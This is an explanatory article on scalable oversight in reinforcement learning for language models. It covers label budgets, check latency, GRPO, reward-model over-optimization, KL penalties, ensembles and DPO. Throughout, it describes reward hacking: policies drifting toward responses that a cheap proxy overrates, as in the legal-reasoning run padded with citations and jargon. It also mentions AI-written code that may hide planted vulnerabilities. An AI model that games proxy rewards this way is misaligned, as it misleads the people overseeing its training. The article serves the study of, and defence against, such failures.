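# When oversight signals are too costly to run inside reinforcement learning loops

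## Why the best check often cannot score every attempt

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it attempt tasks, scoring the attempts, and adjusting the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it after pretraining to improve reasoning and coding, and to instil qualities that people can recognize but cannot easily write down as rules. Every attempt needs a score, and one training run can produce thousands to millions of attempts.

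For many of the properties that matter most, the best available test is slow or costly. A specialist may have to read the work for half an hour, or a computer may have to run a long series of tests. Such a test is an expensive check. Developers usually ration the expensive check and train on a cheap signal instead, a substitute score that a computer can produce for every attempt. Their label budget is the number of times they can afford to run the expensive check. This problem falls under scalable oversight, the study of methods for supervising AI systems when good feedback is scarce.

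### The training loop

The model in training is the policy, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt. A rollout is one complete attempt by the policy at a task. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a report on DeepSeek's mathematical language model, introduced a widely used form of the loop called group relative policy optimization (GRPO). At each step, the policy generates a group of responses to each prompt in a batch, and a reward function scores every response. The algorithm compares each score with the others in its group to calculate the response's advantage. An optimizer then changes the policy's parameters to make responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. The changed policy generates new responses for the next step.

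In its simplest form the advantage is A = r − m, where r is the response's reward and m is the mean reward of its group. The original version also divides by the group's standard deviation s, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, which gives A = (r − m)/s. Suppose the policy writes four responses to a programming problem, and each scores 1 if it passes the tests and 0 if it fails:

| Responses that pass | Group mean | Advantage of a pass / a fail | The same, divided by s |
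|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 0.25 | +0.75 / −0.25 | +1.50 / −0.50 |
| 2 of 4 | 0.50 | +0.50 / −0.50 | +0.87 / −0.87 |
| 3 of 4 | 0.75 | +0.25 / −0.75 | +0.50 / −1.50 |
| 4 of 4 | 1.00 | 0 / none | 0 / none |

Dividing by the spread of scores is disputed. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) objects that it gives extra weight to questions the policy nearly always gets right or nearly always gets wrong, since scores in those groups have the smallest spread. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that without the division, questions the policy almost always fails and only rarely gets right count for less, though the policy may have the most to learn from them.

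Changing one verdict in the table changes every advantage in the group. If a more careful check finds that a second response was also correct, the first response's undivided advantage drops from 0.75 to 0.50, and those of the remaining failures drop from −0.25 to −0.50. A verdict on one response is therefore of little use to the algorithm without verdicts on the others in its group. If all the responses in a group receive the same score, the group has no effect on the policy, so the money spent on scoring it produces no training signal.

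Many versions of the loop also include a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the trained policy has moved from its starting model. It is the average, over responses written by the trained policy, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each response is under that policy than under the starting model. The result is zero if the two models are identical and grows as they diverge. A strong penalty keeps the policy close to behavior the starting model already showed, which limits both what it can learn and how far it can drift toward responses that merely score well. *DeepSeekMath* weighted the penalty at 0.04, while the developers of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a later reasoning model, used 0.001 when training a 32-billion-parameter model and replaced the comparison model with the latest policy every 400 steps.

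### What a verdict on every rollout would cost

One experiment in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 40 steps, with 16 prompts per step and 16 responses to each prompt. This is a small run by current standards, but it produces 16 × 16 × 40 = 10,240 rollouts. If an expert needed 30 minutes to judge each one, judging them all would take 5,120 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work.

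Larger runs would require far more expert time. The 32-billion-parameter run in *DeepSeek-R1* used 32 questions and 16 responses to each, or 512 rollouts per step. At that rate, 400 steps would produce 204,800 rollouts, and scoring them at the same half hour each would take 102,400 expert hours. *DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 responses per question from a pool of about 144,000 questions, so one pass through the pool would produce more than nine million responses.

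Replacing the expert with a strong language model makes each verdict cheaper, but the total cost is still not negligible. *Features as Rewards* (2026) compares two ways of scoring factual claims over the first 300 steps of a run. One uses a Gemini model that searches the web, and the other uses a cheaper pipeline that draws on a model's internal features. The pipeline ran on 128 GPUs for 12.43 hours at $2.40 per GPU-hour, or about $3,800 in total. Web search for the Gemini judge cost $35 per thousand requests, so the search fees alone would exceed the pipeline's entire cost after about 109,000 searches. That is about 364 searches per step, or less than one per rollout in a run with 512 rollouts a step. This comparison leaves out the cost of the judge's own computation and assumes that it answers instantly.

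### Too few labels, or labels too late

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguishes two ways a check can fall short. Throughput is too low when a fixed budget cannot pay for enough labels at the required quality, and latency is too high when the labels arrive too late to be useful. The arithmetic above concerns throughput. A project can ease that problem by spending more or checking a smaller sample. Checking 1% of the 10,240 rollouts takes about 51 expert hours, which many projects could afford.

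Neither remedy reduces latency. Suppose each training step takes ten minutes, so a 40-step run takes six hours and forty minutes, but the check takes a day because it depends on an overnight integration test or on a customer trying the result. If training waits for the verdicts at every step, the run takes 40 days, even if the check is free and handles all 256 of a step's rollouts at once. Checking only two rollouts per step doesn't shorten the run. If training doesn't wait, the run ends before the first verdict arrives.

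Expert review can have both problems at once. One step of the small run requires 128 hours of reading. Ten reviewers would need 12.8 hours each, or a little over a day and a half of work. The full run would take them 64 working days, and the training hardware would sit mostly idle during that time. A team of 256 reviewers on permanent standby would cut the wait to half an hour per step, but the number of paid reading hours would stay the same.

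A compromise is to keep training and apply each verdict when it arrives. By then the policy has changed and might no longer write the response that was judged. Several experiments suggest that training works less well without on-policy data, which are responses sampled from the current policy. *DeepSeekMath* compared fine-tuning on filtered responses from the starting model with fine-tuning on filtered responses from the model as it changed. The two did about equally well early on, but the on-policy version did clearly better later, when the two models' responses had diverged. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) varied how many updates old a rollout could be and still be used for training, and found that allowing older rollouts slowed early learning.

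Old rollouts can also make a training run collapse. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, trained small Llama models while updating the copy that generated the rollouts only once every set number of training updates. The largest learning rate that avoided a collapse in reward was roughly inversely proportional to that interval, so doubling the interval roughly halved the rate. A rate somewhat above the limit did not always cause an immediate collapse, and lowering it could merely delay the collapse. In both of these experiments on lag, the rollouts were late but the scoring was quick. However, a rollout also becomes outdated while it waits to be scored, so a slow check should cause the same problem.

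### What makes the good checks expensive

The most obvious limit is human labor. Shlegeris argues that the central case for oversight research is work that people could understand given enough time, but that is produced in too great a volume for anyone to spend that time on each item. A reviewer of an AI-written code change, for instance, may have to understand part of the code base, the tests the AI added and the purpose of the change before ruling out a planted vulnerability. Developers then have to decide how much oversight to give each action, which determines how subtle a problem they can catch.

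Debate is another candidate. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) describes a version in which two capable but untrusted AI systems compete to persuade a human judge. Each verdict requires computation to generate several long model outputs, as well as a person's time to read them.

Reasoning judges are expensive mostly because of the computation they need. A judge here is a language model that reads and grades a response, and a reasoning judge writes out its thinking first. *Reasoning Is Not Free* (2026) ran matched judges with and without written reasoning and compared the gain in accuracy with the number of extra tokens, the word fragments by which model use is priced. The reasoning brought no gain when both judges reached the same verdict, and there was less room for improvement with larger models. The most trusted judges still tend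 to be large reasoning models. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) used gpt-oss-120b as its gold standard, and a judge of that size needs its own hardware throughout training.

Full test suites need no human reader, but running a large program thousands of times is slow. Li and colleagues treat the complete suite as a check that developers usually have but cannot practically run on every rollout. The survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) advises running code selectively, as a gate, where execution is resource-intensive. It warns against weighted sums in which a good proxy score can make up for code that fails when run.

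An audit may take many steps, each dependent on the last. *TestJack* (2026) describes a procedure for auditing coding attempts that have already passed a benchmark's tests. An auditor picks one surviving attempt at random and looks for an input on which it fails. Any confirmed failure becomes a new test, which the procedure runs on all the other survivors. This repeats until no unaudited attempts remain or the budget runs out. Auditing the first attempt is slow, but the process speeds up as the new tests catch other attempts with the same faults.

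The last kind of check is to wait and see what happens. A standard example is an office-cleaning robot that must throw away candy wrappers but keep stray cellphones. Asking the staff whether they have lost anything is an excellent test of the robot's judgment, but they can answer only after they notice something is missing, and nobody will put up with being asked every few minutes.

### The 2016 statement of the problem

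That robot comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), whose framing of the difficulty later work has largely kept. The designer in this case knows the right objective, or can at least evaluate it, for example by asking how happy the user would be after examining the office in detail for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training example, so training relies on easier checks, such as whether the user seems happy or whether there is visible dirt on the floor. The paper proposed combining rare evaluations of the true objective with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy, either given in advance or learned.

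"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" frames this problem as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, an idea drawn from an informal essay by Paul Christiano, one of the paper's authors. The agent is judged on its performance in every episode, as in ordinary reinforcement learning, but sees its reward in only a small fraction of them. Those episodes may be chosen at random, or the agent may request rewards where they would be most informative, which is called active learning. A crude baseline is to discard the unlabeled episodes and learn slowly from the rest. The goal is to learn almost as fast as if every episode were labeled, for example by training a model to predict the missing rewards. As a first experiment, the paper suggested showing the reward on a random 10% of episodes in a simple balancing task.

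Amodei and colleagues also hoped that a sparse but reliable check would encourage openness. An agent that wants easily obtained, accurate hints about its eventual grade has a reason not to hide a mess under the rug, because hiding it breaks the link between the user's reaction and the real reward. This argument assumes the agent is trying to learn the true reward. In the GRPO loop, training reinforces whichever response scored higher without the policy trying to learn the true reward, so any gain in openness has to come from how the developers build the score.

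Arbital's *Efficient feedback*, another essay by Christiano, explains why feedback is a recurring expense. A labeled set of photographs can train any number of image classifiers, but feedback on a model's own answers is specific to that model, because a different model, or the same model after more training, gives different answers. Christiano suggested training an evaluator alongside the main system, asking people about the most informative cases, and using any available unlabeled data. He saw an advantage in having the evaluator compare answers instead of giving absolute scores, since comparisons stay useful as the system improves and the standard rises.

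Researchers are now trying versions of these ideas on language models. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) studies a setting in which correct answers are expensive and the training method chooses which ones to request. *MemReward* (2026) gives true labels to 20% of rollouts and spreads them to the rest through a graph linking similar questions, lines of reasoning and answers. Across 13 benchmarks in mathematics, question answering and code, its results came close to those of training with every label. With expert review, labeling even 20% of the 10,240-rollout run would still take 2,048 verdicts and 1,024 hours.

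### Whether fewer, costlier labels will do

Shlegeris conjectured that if larger models learn more from each example in reinforcement learning, the best strategy for training very capable ones might be to produce "many fewer and much more expensive labels" than developers use today. He asked for research on how the balance between label quality and quantity shifts with model size.

Mallen and Belrose took up the question within months. They assumed that a high-quality label cost $1 and a weak label, produced by a small model, cost 10 cents, then fine-tuned a stronger model on yes-or-no language tasks under various budgets. Buying only weak labels worked best for budgets up to $64, a mixture worked best between $256 and $512, and buying only high-quality labels worked best from $1,024 upward. The larger of two Llama models also needed fewer good examples, as Shlegeris had guessed. On a broad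 multiple-choice exam, 256 good examples drew out most of what the 70-billion-parameter model knew, while 1,024 did not reliably do the same for the 8-billion-parameter model. Mallen and Belrose call this weak evidence, and it comes from supervised fine-tuning, where the examples stay fixed while the model learns.

*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) trained models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Larger models improved more per problem, although the gain in efficiency flattened beyond 32 billion parameters. Repeating the same problems up to 25 times did no significant harm, but repeating them 100 times led to overfitting. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) used as few as eight training problems. With those eight, a small Qwen model with extra mathematical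 pretraining gained about 30 percentage points on a standard mathematics benchmark, while a Llama model without that pretraining quickly memorized its eight problems and gained about 11.

These results are encouraging for the conjecture only if we are careful about what counts as a label. In mathematics, an expert supplies the answer once, and a computer can then compare thousands of responses with it for free. The Qwen model trained for about 300 steps, with 64 prompts in each, before its reward leveled off, so eight answers were enough to score more than 19,000 groups of responses. When the expert has to judge the response itself, as with an essay or a code change that might hide a vulnerability, repeating a problem produces new responses that the expert must be paid to judge. For checks of that kind, the premise of the conjecture looks sound, at least up to the sizes that Tan and colleagues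 tested, but neither experiment included a price for individual verdicts, and the conclusion is still open.

Developers have to decide where to spend their label budget. Before training, they can collect expert preferences between pairs of responses. They can also use the budget to train a reward model, a cheaper model that predicts the expensive check's verdicts. Sometimes they do this by distillation, in which the cheaper model learns to reproduce a stronger judge's outputs or reasoning. During training, they can run the expensive check only where the reward model is uncertain, or use it to audit some of the many rollouts that the cheap signal has scored. They can also keep the expensive check out of the reward and use it only to evaluate the trained model.

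## How optimization separates a cheap signal from the check it stands for

Before training on a cheap signal, a developer will normally confirm that it agrees with the check it stands for on a sample of ordinary responses. Training then searches for the responses that score highest on the signal. A response can score highly because it is good or because the signal overrates it, and a harder search finds more overrated responses.

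### Picking the best score also picks the largest error

Suppose a policy writes five responses to a prompt. An expert could grade their true quality, but the developer sees only a cheap score, which equals the true quality plus an error. The numbers here are invented:

| Response | True quality | Error | Cheap score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −1 | 7 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 4 | −1 | 3 |
| D | 5 | +4 | 9 |
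| E | 3 | −2 | 1 |

This signal is decent by the usual tests, since its errors average zero and it orders eight of the ten possible pairs correctly. But D, the response with the largest error, has the top score, and its true quality is slightly below the group's average of 5.2, so a random pick would do slightly better on average.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth. Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that one of them has a large error. The example uses best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n responses and the one with the highest proxy score becomes the output. The policy's parameters stay the same, but its outputs shift toward high scores much as they do in training. The standard formula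 for the resulting KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, which gives 1.4 for 10 candidates and 5.9 for 1,000.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, a theoretical paper from 2022, sets a strict standard for a safe signal. It calls a proxy signal hackable if the signal ranks at least one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Few learned signals could meet that standard, so the practical question is how far optimization can go before true quality starts to fall.

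### The 2022 experiments

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Human labels would have cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for the expensive check. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of those labels and optimized a policy against each one. They used best-of-n sampling and proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, mostly without a KL penalty. Researchers still use this design, for example in the 2026 work on reasoning judges.

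At first both models' scores rose. Later the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell, which is over-optimization. One test question was "What is full of holes but still holds water?" From 10 candidates, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which the small model scored at 0.23 and the large model at 0.48. From 100, it chose a description of a tornado, which the small model scored at 0.90 and the large model at −0.34. From 30,000, it chose an answer about potholes, which the large model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge. The large model, which stood in for the check, evidently made errors of its own, and the experiment could not measure how far those errors moved the policy away from what people want.

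Averaged over many questions, the large model's scores followed smooth curves. Gao and colleagues wrote them in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, with the starting score set to zero. In both formulas α sets the size of the early gains and β sets how quickly the losses catch up. The peak is where the slope of the curve is zero:

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
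|---|---|---|
| Score on the expensive check | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β log d − β |
| d at the peak | α/(2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Score at the peak | α²/(4β) | β e^(α/β − 1) |
| d where the whole gain is gone | α/β | e^(α/β) |
| Invented coefficients | α = 1, β = 0.2 | α = 0.6, β = 0.2 |
| KL divergence at the peak | 6.25 | 54.6 |
| Score at the peak | 1.25 | 1.48 |
| KL divergence where the gain is gone | 25 | 403 |

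In the invented best-of-n case, the score peaks at about 1,400 candidates. Losing the whole gain would take about 200 billion candidates, so in practice best-of-n reaches only the start of the decline. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, and its peak is very sensitive to β, which appears in an exponent. If β is 0.15 instead of 0.2, the peak moves from a KL divergence of 55 to 403 and the peak score doubles. A small error in fitting β would make the formula a poor guide to when to stop training.

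### What moved the peak

For reinforcement learning, the same α fitted reward models of every size, while β fell steadily as the reward model grew. A larger reward model therefore gave a higher peak at a greater distance. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly with size. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it also predicted the later results for up to 60,000.

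More labels helped too, though the researchers found no equally simple formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Adding new comparisons helped more than training longer on old ones. Going over 2,000 comparisons four times instead of once reduced the reward model's prediction loss only from 0.686 to 0.684, where guessing would give 0.693. A single pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655.

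Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The optimization method mattered a great deal, since reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement. A KL divergence that is safe for one method is therefore a poor guide to what is safe for the other.

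Random error alone cannot explain the decline in true quality. If true quality and error are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in true quality is the signal's gain multiplied by Var(quality)/(Var(quality) + Var(error)). With equal variances, expected true quality rises by half a point for each point the signal gains, and it never falls. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to responses unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving higher scores to longer answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

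Fresh labels should help with this part of the problem. Suppose training covers a total distance d in k equal stages, with a new reward model for each stage. The reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k. In the invented case, four stages would add about 2.05 to the peak score of 1.48. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, which assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up.

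### How far a policy may move for a given number of labels

The missing formula for labels is the subject of a theory and a set of experiments from 2026. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, start from a deliberately simple model. There is a large stock of possible responses, whose true quality follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Any one prompt makes a fraction p of them suitable as answers. The developer buys M comparisons between pairs of responses and lets the policy move a KL divergence of at most K from a starting policy that chooses without regard to quality. The average gain in true quality, Δ, then has a ceiling:

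Δ ≤ σ √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The ceiling is the lower of two limits. The first arises because very good responses are rare under the starting policy, and making them common increases the KL divergence from that policy. For any positive t, the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

The labels set the second limit. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, of which about 2pM suit a given prompt. The labels carry no information about any other response, so the policy can do no better than find the best of those 2pM. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is, on average, at most σ√(2 log N) above the mean.

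The proof constructs a policy that comes close to the ceiling. Comparing every pair among about √(2M) responses uses up the comparisons and yields a full ranking. The policy then picks the highest-ranked response from a random subset of up to e^K suitable ones. With large budgets, its gain is about σ√(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}), which is within a factor of √2 of the ceiling. Random mistakes in the labels lower the gain for small budgets but don't change the form of the law.

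In practice, K should grow in line with log(pM). A policy that moves less leaves some of the labels' information unused, and the labels have no more information to guide one that moves further. If p is 0.1, the two limits meet at a KL divergence of 7.6 and a gain of 3.9σ with 10,000 comparisons, and at 9.9 and about 4.5σ with 100,000. Ten times as many labels therefore raise the maximum gain by 14%. Doubling the original 3.9σ would take about 80 trillion comparisons.

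This theory explains why gains level off, but not why they turn into losses. In the proof, the proxy signal is the best possible estimate of quality given the labels, so optimizing it harder can change the policy without improving it but cannot lower expected quality. Real reward models extrapolate less reliably, so optimizing against them can lower quality.

In the experiments, a reward model with 70 billion parameters served as the check, and reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters served as the signals standing in for it. The training labels covered 600 to 300,000 comparisons. Aouad and colleagues tested each reward model on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses to each, and recorded the highest true gain at any strength of optimization. For the smallest reward model with best-of-n, a curve based on √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak gain. Curves based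 on log M, √M and M explained 99.0%, 80.3% and 57.1%, respectively.

The results clearly rule out gains that grow in proportion to the number of labels or its square root. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is weaker. Statistical tests could not separate the two for the smallest reward model, but √(log M) fitted better for the larger ones when the labels had no noise. With noise that flipped about a third of the labels, log M fitted the smallest reward model slightly better. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the variety of the labels increased with their number, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest.

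The fits concern the peak's height and do not test whether its position follows the rule for K. The rule gives an absolute distance only if the developer can estimate p. The experiments used no human labels, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

### KL penalties

According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the most common safeguard in training on human preferences is a KL penalty. It relies on the proxy signal being fairly accurate for responses that the starting model would plausibly write. With a penalty of weight λ, the ideal policy multiplies each response's original probability by e^(r/λ), where r is the proxy score, and rescales the results to sum to one. If the signal overrates a response by one point, the response's probability before rescaling is too high by a factor of e^(1/λ), which is 7.4 when λ is 0.5 and about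 22,000 when λ is 0.1. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that the resulting loss of true reward grows exponentially with the size of the error and with 1/λ.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score depended only on how far the policy had moved, not on the penalty. The penalty made training level off sooner, so it worked like stopping early. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

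Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a KL penalty can fail completely if the signal's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. The policy can then behave like the starting model nearly all the time and occasionally produce a response with an enormous error. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and the policy raises that chance to 10/t. The average reward from the signal rises by more than 10, while the KL divergence is about 0.15 for t = 1,000 and about 0.0024 for t = 100,000. As t grows, the penalty shrinks toward zero while the reward stays high, and true quality hardly changes. If the chance of an error above t were e^(−t) instead, raising it to 10/t would require a KL divergence of about 10 however large t was.

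The proof shows that such policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing worth exploiting, because producing its best result 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. Bounded rewards, such as 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing, avoid the problem. But bounding can distort the goal if the extremes matter, as with a stock-trading agent's profits.

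The guarantee that a KL penalty works with light-tailed errors also requires the errors to be independent of true quality. Kwa and colleagues think Gao and colleagues saw over-optimization because this condition was violated, since the features that earn undeserved reward may also make responses worse. For the reward models tested so far, this dependence looks like a more pressing concern than heavy tails.

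KL divergence may also be too lenient where there is little labeled data. If training makes a response a million times more probable, KL divergence counts only the logarithm of that ratio, 13.8. Huang, Zhan and colleagues propose adding a penalty based on chi-squared divergence, which counts the ratio itself, in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024). They prove that this protects against over-optimization in a method that learns from fixed preference data without a separate reward model.

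Changing the reference model for the KL penalty does not necessarily help either. *ARMOR* (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to its best checkpoint, then continued training with a KL penalty measured from that checkpoint. Even with a penalty weight of 0.1, the model improved briefly and then became unstable.

### Early stopping

Stopping training at a fixed KL divergence can fail because accuracy can drop while the divergence is still small. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a GRPO run on legal reasoning in which KL divergence rose only from about 0.001 to 0.007 between steps 15 and 45, but accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% while the proxy reward rose. On a larger set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously got right, and improved on only four. Its answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

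A developer could instead stop training when the cheap signal levels off. *Critical-State RL* (2026) tests this in a toy model in which true quality peaks at 0.565 at step 10 and falls to 0.449 by step 60, while the cheap signal keeps rising. Stopping when true quality stalled took 9.2 steps on average and gave a quality of 0.560. Stopping when the cheap signal stalled took 19.0 steps and gave 0.547. The later stop lost little quality only because the harm written into the toy model built up slowly. In the legal run, accuracy fell by a third within 30 steps.

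The dependable way to choose how far to optimize is to run the full check on a few checkpoints. For best-of-n and some related methods, Khalaf and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, true quality either keeps moving in one direction as optimization gets stronger or changes direction exactly once. A search can therefore find the best strength without testing every value. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, does this using responses that have both proxy and true scores. The proof does not cover reinforcement learning, where a temporary dip might look like the turning point.

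Monteiro Paes and colleagues show that the outcome can also be estimated before any training, from the starting model's responses. The true gain from ideal training on a proxy signal equals the covariance, across those responses, between the true score and the ratio of e^(r/λ) to its average. In their tests, such estimates typically settled with fewer than 1,000 responses per prompt, but needed more when the penalty was weak, because they then depend on rare responses with very high scores. For a hundred prompts, that could mean up to 100,000 verdicts, far too many for most resource-intensive checks. The estimate also describes an ideal policy, and the policies they trained with PPO and GRPO fell well short of it.

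### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble combines the scores of several reward models in the hope that they make different mistakes. Suppose a second model gives response D in the opening example a score of 4 and response A a score of 8. If the ensemble uses the lower of each response's two scores, D gets 4 and A gets 7, so A wins. But if the second model also overrates D and gives it 8, D still wins.

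Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, repeated the 2022 design with ensembles of five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds. Taking the lowest score, or subtracting a penalty for disagreement from the average, removed all visible over-optimization in best-of-n with up to 12,500 candidates. With PPO, these methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of weight 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably reducing final quality. A KL penalty alone had to be 20 times as strong to eliminate it, and that noticeably reduced final quality.

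Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) got less encouraging results with human preference data in *Helping or Herding?*. For each task and model size, they trained 25 reward models, using five pretraining runs and fine-tuning five times from each. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best. Ensembles that mixed pretraining runs did better than those that varied only the fine-tuning. On one summarization task, best-of-n with a mixed ensemble beat the starting policy 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% for a single reward model. Building a mixed ensemble takes a lot of compute, because it requires pretraining several models from scratch.

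Adding reward models to an ensemble removes only the errors they do not share. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that, as an ensemble grows, the trained policy's true reward approaches what training on the average of all such reward models would give. If that average is biased, the trained policy will be too. Eisenstein and colleagues found several biases that every ensemble member shared. In their data for training a helpful assistant, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were lists. After training against the mixed ensemble, about half of the policy's answers were lists.

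## Spending the expensive check in advance on preference data

KL penalties, early stopping and ensembles all limit the damage from a signal that is queried on every rollout. A developer can avoid such queries by running the expensive check before training starts. The starting model or another model writes two responses to each of many prompts. The developer uses the expensive check to pick the better response in each pair, and training uses only the stored verdicts. Training never waits for a verdict, so even a check that takes a week doesn't slow it down.

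The label budget still limits the number of pairs. If an expert again needs half an hour per response, each pair takes an hour. A check that passes or fails single responses can also supply pairs, because the developer can match a passing response with a failing one on the same prompt. But if all the responses to a prompt pass, or all fail, they yield no pair. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, had to skip roughly half of the mathematics problems in each batch of one run for this reason.

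### From the KL penalty to a loss on pairs

The standard way to train on stored pairs is direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from 2023. It starts from the same objective as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty but needs no reward model and no new responses during training. Lambert gives the full derivation in *Direct Alignment Algorithms*, a chapter of the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

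For a given prompt, let π₀(y) be the probability of response y under the starting model and π(y) its probability under the policy. With a KL penalty of weight λ (papers on DPO usually write β), the goal is to maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − λ Σ π(y) log(π(y)/π₀(y))

where r(y) is the reward and the sums run over all possible responses. Dividing by −λ turns this into the problem of minimizing

Σ π(y) [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − r(y)/λ]

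The solution is the ideal policy from the discussion of KL penalties, π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/λ) / Z, where Z rescales the probabilities to sum to one. The term in square brackets equals log(π(y)/π*(y)) − log Z, so the whole sum is the KL divergence of π from π* minus the constant log Z. It is smallest when π = π*.

Computing Z would require the reward of every possible response, which is impractical. DPO gets around this by solving the same formula for the reward:

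r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + λ log Z

On this reading, every policy is optimal for some reward. That implied reward is high for responses the policy has made more probable and low for those it has made less probable.

The verdicts come in through the Bradley–Terry model of preferences. It assumes that response w beats response l with probability σ(r(w) − r(l)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Both responses answer the same prompt, so λ log Z cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. DPO then puts the policy in training in place of π* and takes the negative logarithm of the probability of the verdict:

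loss = −log σ(m), where m = λ [log(π(w)/π₀(w)) − log(π(l)/π₀(l))]

Here is the loss for one invented pair, with λ = 0.1:

| | Log-probability of winner | Log-probability of loser | m | σ(m) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | −40 | −38 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| Winner rises, loser falls | −37 | −43 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |
| Both fall | −42 | −48 | 0.8 | 0.69 | 0.371 |

Each training step pushes the winner's log-probability up and the loser's down, with a strength of λσ(−m). For this pair the strength is 0.050 at the start and 0.031 once m reaches 0.8, so pairs that the policy already ranks correctly count for less. The strength doesn't depend on how much better the winner was, so a pair in which the loser contains a hidden security hole starts with the same strength as a pair that differs only in tone.

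### How probability can move to an unlabeled response

The last two rows of the table have the same loss, although the winner became 20 times more probable in one and 7 times less probable in the other. The loss depends only on the gap between the two labeled responses, so it doesn't directly limit how the probabilities of other responses change.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses. An expert compares A with B and prefers A, but never sees C, which is bad. The numbers are again invented, and λ is 0.1:

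| | A | B | C | Loss | KL divergence | Average quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True quality | 8 | 4 | 1 | | | |
| Starting model | 45% | 45% | 10% | 0.693 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Good outcome | 81% | 9% | 10% | 0.589 | 0.33 | 6.9 |
| Bad outcome | 9% | 1% | 90% | 0.589 | 1.79 | 1.7 |

In both outcomes the policy writes A nine times as often as B, so the loss is the same. The bad outcome is the ideal policy for a reward that places C above A, and the verdicts are all consistent with that reward because none of them concerns C. Running the expensive check once on the trained policy's output would expose the problem, but this scheme runs the check only before training.

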